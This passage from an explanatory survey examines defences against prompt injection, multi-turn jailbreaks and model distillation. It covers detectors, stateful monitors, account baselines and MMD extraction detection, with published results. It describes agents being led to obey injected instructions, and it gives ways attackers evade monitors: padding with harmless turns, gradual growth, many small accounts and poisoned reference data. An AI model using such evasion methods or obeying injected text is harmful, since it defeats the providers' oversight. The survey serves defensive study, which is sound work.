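Chen and colleagues tested how much revising an injection increases its success, starting with injections found on real websites. They gave seven agents 1,024 tasks each. If the original injection failed, one model examined what the agent had done and others rewrote the text, for up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After revision, the success rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. These rates measure how often injections misled agents, so they cannot be used as rates of detector evasion. They do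 show that a single trial of a fixed attack is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a detector more directly in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a system prompt and had a language model try to extract them in rounds of ten attempts. The attacking model kept the best attempts, rewrote them and sometimes tried a new approach. One of the defences screened each incoming message with phrase rules and then with a language-model classifier. The attacker first obtained a nearly complete leak from it in round 39, after about 390 attempts. Defences that only instructed the model to protect the secrets lasted between 49 and 277 rounds.

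Real attackers may have less information and fewer attempts, and the number of attempts matters. After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, none of the defended systems had suffered a complete leak, although some had begun to reveal parts of the prompt. If a detector had an independent 99% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker would have a 22% chance of getting past it at least once in 25 attempts and a 98% chance in 390. A detector that would eventually fail could therefore still be very useful to a service that notices repeated failed attempts and stops the sender. This protection is weaker if the attacker can continue from new accounts, and a program can easily send 390 messages.

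Limiting the attacker's information offered little protection in the same experiment. The attacking model saw only the replies, as an ordinary user would, and did not know the secrets or the defence's rules. Both sides used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off, so the number of rounds may not apply to other models. Lack of feedback is a greater obstacle in indirect injection, because someone who plants text on a web page cannot usually watch a stranger's agent read it, whereas Chen and colleagues gave their attacker a detailed account of each failure. But if the agent is a public product, the attacker can practise on their own copy and publish only the version that works.

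The low success rate of the original web injections suggests that many current attackers do not go to this trouble. It cannot show how many do, because the benchmark leaves out injections that nobody detected. The reply is therefore reasonable for crude attacks sent in bulk, but it is a poor reason to trust a detector against someone who can test attacks in private, especially if one success would do serious harm.

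### Output checks in application code

Only one defence never failed in the tests by Deep and colleagues, and it worked by checking the model's answers. Before the user saw an answer, ordinary program code searched it for text from the system prompt and blocked it if there was a match. They ran this filter three times alone and three times with all the other defences, with 5,000 attacks per run, and no run produced a leak. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so the figure may refer to each configuration.

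Such a filter has a much easier task than a detector that reads incoming messages, because it has to recognise only a few known strings, whereas there are endless ways to ask for a secret. The filter also does not interpret the text, so an attacker cannot use the wording to change its rule. The check on who owns a hotel booking is reliable for the same reason.

The perfect score partly reflects how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. Both the filter and the scoring looked for exact text, so an answer that paraphrased the system prompt or spelled out a secret in another form could pass the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also describe attacks that revealed something about a secret through changes in the model's refusals, without the model writing it down. They did not measure how often the filter would block harmless answers, for example when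 a support assistant repeats a sentence from its instructions. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing and that the paper recommends.

Without the output filter and with all the other defences in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions, but none revealed a secret. In that test, the imperfect defences were much stronger together than any had been alone.

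The exact-match filter also requires the company to know in advance what must not appear. A company can list its passwords, though it is better to keep them out of the prompt, but it cannot list every dangerous answer to a jailbreak or every sentence that a hidden instruction might add to a summary. If an injected line makes the travel assistant cancel the customer's booking, the reply may contain no secret for the filter to match.

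## Tracking how prompts change within a conversation

Attackers often reword a failed request in the same conversation, and so do honest users when the model's answer doesn't address what they meant. A stateful monitor updates a record of the conversation after each turn (one user message and the model's answer), so it can take the earlier attempts into account.

The server has to keep this record itself, because a sender can delete turns from the history that an application resends. Even then, the record covers only one conversation, so a user can get an empty record by opening a new chat, or split the task among several accounts.

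### What the monitor stores and computes

The simplest measure is how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening request. The server stores an embedding of that request, embeds a summary of the conversation after each turn, and calculates the cosine distance between the two embeddings. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses this distance as one of three signals in a framework called Conversational Risk Accumulation.

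The server can also store embeddings of forbidden subjects and check whether the conversation is getting closer to one of them, which distance from the opening request doesn't show. Suppose two conversations with the travel assistant both end at a distance of 0.6 from their opening requests. One has moved on to visas and stays about 0.8 from every forbidden subject, while the other's distance to the nearest forbidden subject has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.4. The method can't recognise a forbidden subject that nobody has added to the list.

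The server can detect rewording by storing an embedding of each refused request and comparing later requests with it. A very similar request soon after a refusal suggests that the user is trying again. Mishra and colleagues' framework instead measures whether the model is refusing less often. It marks each recent answer as a refusal (1) or not (0), fits a straight line to the marks, and raises the score when the line slopes down. If the model refuses three times and then answers three times, the line falls by about 0.26 per turn. One weak point is that the published software recognises refusals by keywords. On 200 test turns, its marks agreed with those of Llama Guard 3 only 11.5% of the time, no better than chance.

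The framework's remaining signal tracks how much the model has revealed about each person or organisation. For a person, the details might be name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact information. The score depends on the sensitivity of each detail and on the square of the share revealed. Revealing three of the six details gives a factor of 0.25 and revealing all six gives 1, so the later details count for more. The squaring reflects a familiar privacy problem, in which harmless facts about someone become sensitive when a stranger combines them.

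### Adding up suspicion over six turns

The monitor also needs to accumulate risk over time, which it can do by applying the cumulative-sum test to one score per turn. In this invented example, the service blocks any single request that scores 0.8 or more. The running total has an allowance of 0.3 and a limit of 1.0.

| Turn | The user asks the travel assistant | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
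| 1 | how hotels confirm bookings | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | how they tell guests that a payment failed | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | what wording gets a quick reply | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | for a sample notice in one hotel's style | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | for a line asking guests to enter their card again | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 6 | how to send the notice to a list of guests | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The first score is below the allowance of 0.3, so the total stays at zero. Each later turn adds its score minus the allowance, and the total passes the limit at turn six, although no single request scored as high as 0.8.

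A user could defeat this test by adding a few harmless questions. If the user asked about the weather after every turn, and each of those questions scored 0, the total would fall by up to 0.3 each time. It would never rise above 0.3, so the alarm would never sound. The operator could reduce the allowance to zero so that the total never fell, but then every long conversation would eventually cause an alarm. For example, harmless turns that scored 0.05 each would reach the limit at turn 20.

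### Honest conversations with the same pattern

The six questions in the table could come from a fraudster or from a hotel manager whose payment system has just failed. The words would be the same in both cases, so no score based on the conversation alone can distinguish the fraudster from the manager. The operator would need other evidence, such as whether the account belongs to a hotel.

A clarified question causes a similar problem. Suppose a traveller asks how to open a locked suitcase, and the model refuses because the suitcase might be stolen. She explains that it is hers and she has forgotten the code, which a thief could also say, and the model helps. Both rewording signals rise, because her new message is very similar to the refused one and the model went from refusing to helping.

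A harmless change of subject can look more suspicious than an attack. Mishra and colleagues compared 750 conversations in which people gradually steered a model towards harmful answers with 132 ordinary chats of the same length, three user messages each. A weighted sum of their three signals had an AUC of 0.083, so a randomly chosen attack had only about an 8% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen ordinary chat. They explain that the distance signal responds to variety in the subjects. People move freely between subjects in ordinary chats, while an attacker may stay close to one.

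The signal for revealed details can also score harmless conversations above attacks. In one group of tests, the attacks collected facts about fictional people, and the harmless conversations discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie. The harmless answers contained more recognisable names and places, and the weighted sum usually gave them the higher score.

### A learned memory in DeepContext

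A developer can also train a network to decide what to remember, instead of choosing the signals by hand. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector that converts each user message into an embedding and passes it to a recurrent network, which carries a memory of 2,048 numbers from one turn to the next. The network updates each number as follows:

new memory = (1 − *z*) × old memory + *z* × proposed memory

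The network calculates a proposed memory from the new message and the old memory. It then moves the old memory towards the proposed one by a fraction *z*, which it also calculates and which lies between 0 and 1. If the old value is 0.2, the proposed value is 0.8 and *z* is 0.25, the new value is 0.35. A classifier then takes both the memory and the current message as input, so an openly harmful request can trigger an alarm even without any history.

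Albrethsen and colleagues trained the detector on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The table below shows some of the results, with the average turn at which each detector first raised an alarm in the last column.

| Detector | F1 | Attacks caught | Alarms that were right | Turns to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
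| DeepContext | 0.84 | 83% | 86% | 4.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 60% | 76% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 nano, asked to judge | 0.65 | 55% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 36% | 84% | 3.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 42% | 65% | 6.1 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 11% | 62% | 8.0 |

Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, appears to detect attacks the fastest, but it caught only 36% of them. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that the attacks it caught were mostly obvious ones, which lowers its average detection time.

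DeepContext's figures imply that it flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Its lead over the other detectors may also be smaller on new attacks, because three of the collections used for testing also supplied training examples. The individual conversations were different, but Fomin's results show how much sharing collections can help a detector. The attacks were also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns compared with four. A network that counts turns could use this difference, and Albrethsen and colleagues report no test with conversations of equal length. They work at Highflame, the company that develops DeepContext.

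DeepContext is fast because it reads only the new message at each turn. It took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 317 for GPT-5 nano, which also had to send its answer over a network.

### Conversational Risk Accumulation

Mishra and colleagues controlled for length by giving every conversation in their main benchmark eight user messages. The benchmark contains 600 attacks and 600 harmless conversations on matching topics, in three families. Some attacks split a forbidden request into parts, some wear down the model's refusals, and some collect details about a person. For a second version, GPT-4o-mini reworded the conversation templates.

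The benchmark compares the weighted sum of the three signals with CRA-Net, a small recurrent network. CRA-Net's inputs are the signals and other numbers, such as the length of each answer. Mishra and colleagues also trained a variant to ignore features that reveal which family an attack belongs to. The table gives AUCs and the false-positive rates at a detection rate of 90%.

| Detector | Original wording | Reworded |
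|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 / 67% | 0.57 / 73% |
| CRA-Net | 0.99 / 1% | 0.83 / 43% |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore attack families | 0.92 / 29% | 0.92 / 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole conversation | 1.00 / 0% | 1.00 / 0% |

CRA-Net's near-perfect first result came partly from memorising the benchmark's phrases. The variant was more stable, but its false-positive rate would still be far too high for a live service. GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes on either version, which suggests that a model that reads the text can easily recognise the generated attacks.

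CRA-Net was much worse at detecting unfamiliar attacks. Mishra and colleagues added two more attack families and tested CRA-Net on each of the five after training it on the other four. The AUC averaged 0.63. It was 1.00 on attacks that wear down refusals, but 0.34 on divided requests and 0.42 on collected details, both worse than guessing.

The networks did better on attacks written by people. The variant, trained only on generated conversations, reached an AUC of 0.93 in distinguishing 750 such attacks from 222 ordinary chats. With a threshold chosen on the generated conversations, however, CRA-Net caught only 21% of the human-written attacks and flagged 2% of the ordinary chats.

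On the five-family benchmark, the variant flagged every ordinary chat at a threshold of 0.476 and none of 1,000 at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues recommend the higher threshold, and report that the variant caught every attack in their test at that setting. But they chose the threshold on the same 1,000 chats, and the two settings are so close that a slight change in traffic could bring back the false alarms. They also list a 90% detection rate at the lower threshold, which cannot be right for the same test because raising a threshold never catches more attacks. The 90% is probably the target they set on other data.

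The framework's speed depends on how the operator implements it. CRA-Net itself takes less than a millisecond, but the reference software recalculates the three signals over the whole conversation at each turn. This took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn one. Llama Guard 3 processed a complete eight-turn conversation in 84 milliseconds.

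### Sequential monitors and the Oxford benchmark

A third design uses a general language model to judge the conversation so far after each new message. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) tested this approach with DecomposedHarm, a human-checked dataset of harmful tasks divided into innocent-looking steps. The monitor receives the user's messages and any tool results, but not the assistant's replies, and returns the probability that the user has a harmful goal. It can therefore detect that a user has repeated a request, but not that the model refused it the first time. The paper reported that even cheap models work well as monitors.

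Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford retested these monitors as part of their benchmark of about 6,200 agent conversations. They started from DecomposedHarm's 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks, which contain only user messages. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tool results. Another 582 conversations contain the same attacks with harmless requests mixed in, and 1,644 follow an attack up to a point where the agent refuses. The remaining 2,828 concern prompt injection. For these, Gemma continued recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, so that the agent either obeyed the injected instruction or ignored it.

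Of the 17 monitor configurations, 14 prompt a general model in different ways and three use specialised safety classifiers. They differ in how much of the conversation they read and what they judge. One configuration uses a first call to pick out suspicious quotes and a second to score those quotes without reading the conversation. The table gives results for five configurations with Gemma as the monitor. Each detection rate is measured at a threshold that gives at most 10% false positives, and a dash means no threshold met this limit.

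| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: caught | Injection: AUC | Injection: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; its action | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| Whole conversation; overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | – |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Selected quotes from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 | 99.5% |
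| User messages and tool results; harmful goal (2025 prompt) | 0.95 | 94% | 0.51 | – |

Reading the whole conversation helped to detect divided tasks. On all nine models that ran both versions, the monitor that judged overall intent had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the one that read only the latest agent message. On these tasks, the two main whole-conversation monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even on a model with only 2 billion parameters, which supports the 2025 claim about cheap models. On injections, however, the AUC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 0.98 on a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 on the smallest.

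These results assume a generous false-alarm limit of 10%. When Pramod and colleagues lowered it to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold on Gemma. The monitors score conversations from 1 to 10, and too many harmless ones receive the highest scores.

The conversations are also synthetic. Gemma was given the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's replies, which could have left clues for a monitor. Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 attacks without giving Gemma the goal, and the AUC of the intent monitor over the first eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. This makes an obvious leak unlikely, although other patterns in the same model's writing could still help the monitor.

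### Harmless requests mixed into an attack

The running total in the invented example failed when the user asked about the weather between steps. The three designs might handle such unrelated questions differently, but the evidence is uneven.

DeepContext's network could learn to keep its memory nearly unchanged during harmless turns. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report testing this, so it is unknown how well the detector resists padding with such turns.

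One of the attack families that Mishra and colleagues added places a harmful request among long harmless ones. The weighted sum usually ranked these attacks below harmless conversations, with an AUC of 0.26. CRA-Net reached 0.97 after training on similar examples, but only 0.64 when this family was left out of its training data. The network can therefore learn to recognise a particular kind of padding, but is unreliable on kinds it was not trained on.

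The 2025 paper found that random harmless steps made divided tasks harder for its monitors to recognise. In the Oxford version, Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with a probability of one half, which lengthened the average attack from 30 to 42 messages. With Gemma as the monitor, detection rates fell by 1 to 5 percentage points and AUCs changed by at most 0.012. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation still receives all the harmful steps. An attacker could add far more than one harmless request per gap, but the benchmark does not test this.

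Heavy padding with harmless text may be a greater problem. When Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language-model detectors only the last five turns of each conversation, three did better than with the full text and one did equally well. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51. Albrethsen and colleagues think harmless text in a long conversation dilutes the signs of an attack. Checking only recent turns reduces this effect, but an attacker can wait until the earlier steps are no longer checked.

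Rereading the whole conversation after every message also takes a lot of compute. If each message has 100 tokens, the monitor processes 5,500 tokens over 10 messages and 505,000 over 100. The compute a recurrent detector needs grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation.

### Judging content or actions

The monitors that judged content did little better than guessing on injections, largely because every injection conversation in the benchmark contains the malicious instruction, even the harmless ones. The benchmark counts a conversation as harmless if the agent ignores the instruction and harmful if the agent obeys it, so a monitor that scores the agent's action can separate the two groups.

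To test this explanation, Pramod and colleagues changed one of the 2025 prompts so that the monitor also read the assistant's messages and judged its latest action. The AUC on injections rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma as the monitor, and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6 27B.

An AUC of 0.52 therefore means that the content monitor couldn't tell whether the agent had obeyed malicious instructions, though it may still have detected the instructions themselves. A company that wants to remove poisoned documents would want an alarm in both cases, but one trying to stop agents from doing harm would not want to interrupt an agent that had correctly ignored the instructions.

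### High AUC with poor timing

This benchmark computes the AUC from the highest score that a monitor gives at any point in a conversation. If a monitor gives an attack 9 out of 10 at message 14 and never gives a harmless conversation more than 5, it has ranked the attack correctly. The AUC would be the same if the 9 had come at message 3 or message 70.

Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured whether the first flag fell inside the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the tool call that carries out the attacker's goal. In their phishing example, the agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14, before the window opens. A flag on the draft counts as early because an unsent draft has not harmed anyone.

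The next table shows when four of the Gemma monitors first flagged the divided attacks. Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold in advance using a separate set of harmless conversations, aiming for 10% false positives.

| Monitor | Before the window | Inside it | After it | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; its action | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Whole conversation; overall intent | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
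| Whole conversation; latest action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Selected quotes | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

Almost all the badly timed flags were early. The two monitors that read the whole conversation caught the most attacks, but they also raised flags earliest. The monitor that read only the latest message missed more attacks, but it placed more of its flags inside the window than either of the other two did.

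Choosing the best threshold after the test, as the paper does for its main results, makes the timing look better. The share of flags inside the window rises to 43% for the monitor that judges the latest action and to 50% for the one that scores quotes. The lower figures in the table are a better guide to live use.

Part of the problem is that the intent monitor also scored the user's messages. It often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it, but the window begins with the agent's reply. When Pramod and colleagues counted only flags on the agent's messages, the share inside the window rose from 17% to 41% at the best threshold.

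Whether an early flag counts as an error depends mainly on how one regards preparation. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on preparatory steps such as drafting a phishing email or searching for someone's password. Two were on actions that were already harmful but that the labels marked as harmful too late, and only one was a mistake. An operator who wants to stop fraud might welcome a flag on the draft. But many people write similar drafts for honest reasons, such as training staff to recognise phishing, and an automatic block at that point would stop them too.

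The exact start of the window is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 marked the first harmful commitment in each divided attack. GPT-5.6 Sol independently marked 40 of these attacks and chose the same message in 27. When Pramod and colleagues started the window four messages earlier, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points at the best thresholds.

### When the model has already refused

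Pramod and colleagues copied attacks up to the agent's first harmful commitment and replaced that commitment with a refusal. They count the resulting conversations as harmless because the agent never acts. These conversations show what happens when a monitor treats a refusal as further evidence against the user.

The monitor that judged overall intent flagged between 82% and 99% of them on nine of the ten models tested. On most models, it scored the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10. When the agent refuses on the grounds that the requests look like fraud, the monitor counts that explanation as confirmation that they are.

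The monitors that judged actions almost never flagged the refusal. But on most models, they flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations at earlier steps, far above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless traffic.

Whether these flags are errors depends on what the provider uses them for. They are unnecessary for stopping the agent, because it has already stopped. They may help find people who keep attempting fraud, but the traveller with the locked suitcase would also have a refusal on her record. Treating her fairly requires checking what she asked for next and whether her explanation made the request acceptable.

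## Comparing a user with past behaviour and with other users

A thief who uses a stolen API key may send only requests that look harmless, but the account's behaviour usually changes. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider can detect such a change by keeping an account baseline, a statistical description of the account's normal use. It can also build a baseline from other accounts. This helps against mass copying, because someone who copies a model from their first day has no earlier normal use to compare with.

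### Building a baseline

The provider calculates summary figures for an account's requests over a past period, such as eight weeks, and then calculates the same figures for new activity. In this invented example, the account belongs to the travel agency.

| Feature | Normal weekday | Yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 2,000 requests | 3,500 requests |
| Timing | 5% between midnight and 6 a.m. | 30% between midnight and 6 a.m. |
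| Topics | hotels 60%, flights 30%, visas 10% | hotels 40%, flights 20%, visas 10%, programming 30% |
| Prompt template | 99% use the agency's system prompt | 70% use it |
| Settings | temperature 0.3 | 0.3 in 70% of requests, 1.0 in the rest |
| Tools | hotel search, booking lookup | the same two, and one that runs code |

To check a user's daily request volume, the provider can take the median of past weekdays and a measure of how much they vary. If the median is 2,000 requests and half of those days were within 150 of it, yesterday's total of 3,500 was (3,500 − 2,000) / 150 = 10 times that distance above the median. Weekends need their own baseline, because a normal, quiet Sunday would look unusual compared with weekdays.

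The provider can sort requests into topics by their embeddings and compare each topic's share of yesterday's requests with its usual share. If the shares of four topics differ by 20, 10, 0 and 30 percentage points, half the sum of the differences is (20 + 10 + 0 + 30) / 2 = 30 percentage points, so 30% of yesterday's requests would have to change topic to restore the usual mix. To find templates, software can remove names, dates and numbers from the prompts and count the remaining texts, so that "Cancel booking 4471" and "Cancel booking 9020" count as the same template.

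### The account's own past and similar accounts

Comparing an account with its own past works well for detecting a stolen key, because the thief's habits differ from the owner's. It misses an account opened for abuse, because the abuse is the baseline. Comparing the account with similar ones can catch this. If a new customer registers as a travel agency but asks only for graded solutions to mathematics problems, the account differs from other travel agencies from the start. But this comparison would also flag the linguist for her rare word lists, although they are normal for her.

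The result also depends on how the provider chooses the group. Customers can lie about their industry. If the provider instead groups accounts by behaviour, a large network of abusive accounts may form its own group, in which each member looks normal.

New accounts have little or no past, so the provider can start with the group's average and give the account's own record more weight as it grows:

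baseline = (*n* × own average + *m* × group average) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of days of history and *m* sets how much weight the group receives. Suppose similar accounts average 100 requests a day, a new account averages 400, and *m* is 20. After 5 days the baseline is 160, and after 60 days it is 325. An attacker who abandons each account within a week is therefore compared mainly with the group.

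### Gradual change and sudden growth

Honest customers change their habits, so the provider has to update the baseline. An attacker can exploit the updates by changing slowly. Suppose the provider compares each week with the one before and raises an alarm when volume grows by more than 50%. An account that grows by 20% a week never triggers the alarm, yet after 13 weeks it sends nearly 11 times as many requests as at the start. A comparison with a fixed starting week would trigger the alarm after three weeks, when volume is up 73%. But a successful new company can grow just as quickly, and a fixed baseline would keep flagging it.

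Sudden growth can be innocent too. If the agency launches a mobile app, its volume might rise from 2,000 to 20,000 requests in a day. If the agency sends safety identifiers, the provider can check whether the number of end users rose in proportion, for example from 500 to 5,000, while the topics and template stayed the same. A matching rise is only supporting evidence, since a thief who controls the key can invent identifiers.

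A new automated agent is harder to distinguish from theft. An agent that rebooks cancelled flights overnight would bring a new prompt, new tools and night-time traffic, much like yesterday's activity in the table. The provider could check whether the new requests come from the agency's usual servers, or ask the agency. Once the agency confirms the change, the agent should have its own baseline, because a combined one would have to allow for both patterns and a thief could hide more easily in the wider range.

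### Comparing whole windows of requests

Several features in the table reduce the text to a few categories, which can hide a change in the content of an account's requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) compares the texts more directly. It describes a detector for model extraction, which includes distillation. The detector evaluates 1,500 requests at a time, because a single extraction query may be an ordinary medical question or a sentence from Wikipedia.

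It first converts every request in the window into an embedding. It then compares the window with an equally large batch of past harmless requests, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x*′) + E *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 E *k*(*x*, *y*)

In this formula, *x* and *x*′ are two different harmless requests, *y* and *y*′ are two different requests from the new window, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function *k* measures how similar two embeddings are:

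*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−|*x* − *y*|² / (2σ²))

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of σ, so the score depends less on any one value.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 among harmless requests, 0.70 among new requests, and 0.25 between the two groups. Then MMD² = 0.30 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. The new requests closely resemble one another but not the harmless ones, as they might if a program were generating them. If the three averages are instead 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30, MMD² is only 0.01.

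Two harmless batches also differ slightly by chance, so the detector needs a threshold. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores, which requires no examples of attacks. In use, the detector compares each new window with 20 harmless batches and flags the window if the average score is above the threshold.

In the main test, a threshold at the 95th percentile flagged only 0.3% of harmless windows, although about 5% might be expected. The average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison per window, the false-positive rate was 5.3%.

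### Test results and older detectors

Liu and colleagues tested fourteen pairs of attack and harmless traffic from four extraction scenarios. One scenario used generated medical questions, and another used reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template. The other two used text derived from Wikipedia to copy models for tasks such as judging film reviews. They also mixed attacks with harmless requests, as happens when an attacker adds ordinary questions or when one window contains requests from several users.

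They adapted six earlier detectors to the same windows. The table compares MMD with three of them. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far requests lie from the centre of the harmless requests, taking their spread into account. SEAT counts pairs of very similar requests. The last four columns give detection rates for different shares of attack requests in the window.

| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | 5% attacks | 10% attacks | 25% attacks | 100% attacks |
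|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged about one harmless window in seven.

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA (2019) to protect image classifiers. It measures the distance from each query to its nearest neighbour and raises an alarm when these distances no longer follow the bell-shaped distribution expected of normal use. Juuti and colleagues reported that it caught every attack without a false alarm. When Liu and colleagues applied the original method to text, it flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than guessing. The version in the table uses text embeddings and a threshold set on harmless text.

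MMD needs many requests to detect a diluted attack. In tests on five of the pairs, when 5% of the requests in a window were attacks, it flagged 74.4% of windows of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of windows of 100. An account that sends 100 requests a day would take 15 days to fill the larger window. The detector caught nearly all unmixed attacks at every window size tested. A flag applies to the whole window, so if the window pools several users, someone still has to find out which of them sent the suspicious requests.

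An attacker can also choose queries that resemble normal traffic. In a test by Liu and colleagues, this reduced detection from 84% to 70% when attacks made up 5% of the window, but it also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Detection remained at 100% once attacks made up 10% of the window. They tested only one task and expect that a stronger attacker could do better.

The detector would probably do worse in a live service than in the main results. In several pairs, the attacks were Wikipedia text and the harmless requests were film reviews or news, so the detector could succeed by recognising a different source. Fomin found the same problem with injection datasets. The harmless windows also came from the same collection as the reference data, so they included no product launches, new agents or honest customers with unusual interests. The 0.3% rate therefore leaves out the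 cases most likely to cause false alarms.

### Attacks inside the reference data

The account in the earlier example grows slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold, so its baseline adjusts to the growth. Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect by adding attack requests to the supposedly harmless reference data and recalculating the threshold.

| Attacks in the reference data | Harmless windows flagged | Windows with 5% attacks caught | Windows with 10% attacks caught |
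|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 5% of the reference data was attacks, a window with 5% attacks looked normal and a clean window looked suspicious. At 10%, the detector flagged nearly all clean windows and none with 10% attacks. Windows containing only attacks still stood out in every case.

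Since the provider still has to update the reference data, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with trusted data, controlling later additions and repeatedly checking the false-positive rate on recent harmless traffic. They did not test how quickly performance declines as traffic changes.

### Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. The table below is based entirely on Anthropic's account.

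| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Evidence Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable versions of sensitive questions | coordinated timing, shared payment methods, metadata traced to researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, control of computers, vision | metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
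| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use and coordination of tools | metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

One of the prompts Anthropic gives as an example casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for complete reasoning. It would look harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which would produce training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

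Repetition and volume alone would be weak evidence. The travel agency also sends the same system prompt with every request, and at 2,000 requests a day it would reach DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in 75 days. Companies that test their own products also use models to grade thousands of answers. The case against the three companies therefore relies heavily on the links between accounts and on metadata that Anthropic has not published.

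The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access and replace banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with requests from unrelated customers, much like the mixed windows in the MMD test.

Diao, Gai and colleagues argue in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) that a provider can easily notice one account collecting data at high speed, but not hundreds of accounts that each behave like an ordinary user. They make this objection to PRADA and to two newer methods, QUEEN and D-ADD. QUEEN alters the model's outputs once a user's pattern of queries becomes suspicious, and D-ADD compares the distribution of each account's queries with normal use. Anthropic's figures support the argument. The campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, although some accounts may have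 sent far more than others.

Anthropic's September report gives even lower figures for some later activity. It alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. Because these requests came from real customers, they might also lack the repeated wording that marked the earlier campaigns. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign in the report, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. That campaign was easier to recognise because Alibaba's software allegedly added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

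In February, Anthropic said it uses classifiers that detect distillation, "behavioral fingerprinting" of traffic, checks for prompts that elicit reasoning, and tools that find coordinated accounts. It reported no detection or false-positive rates for them, so it is unclear how many campaigns they miss or how many honest customers they flag.

### Replies to the accusations

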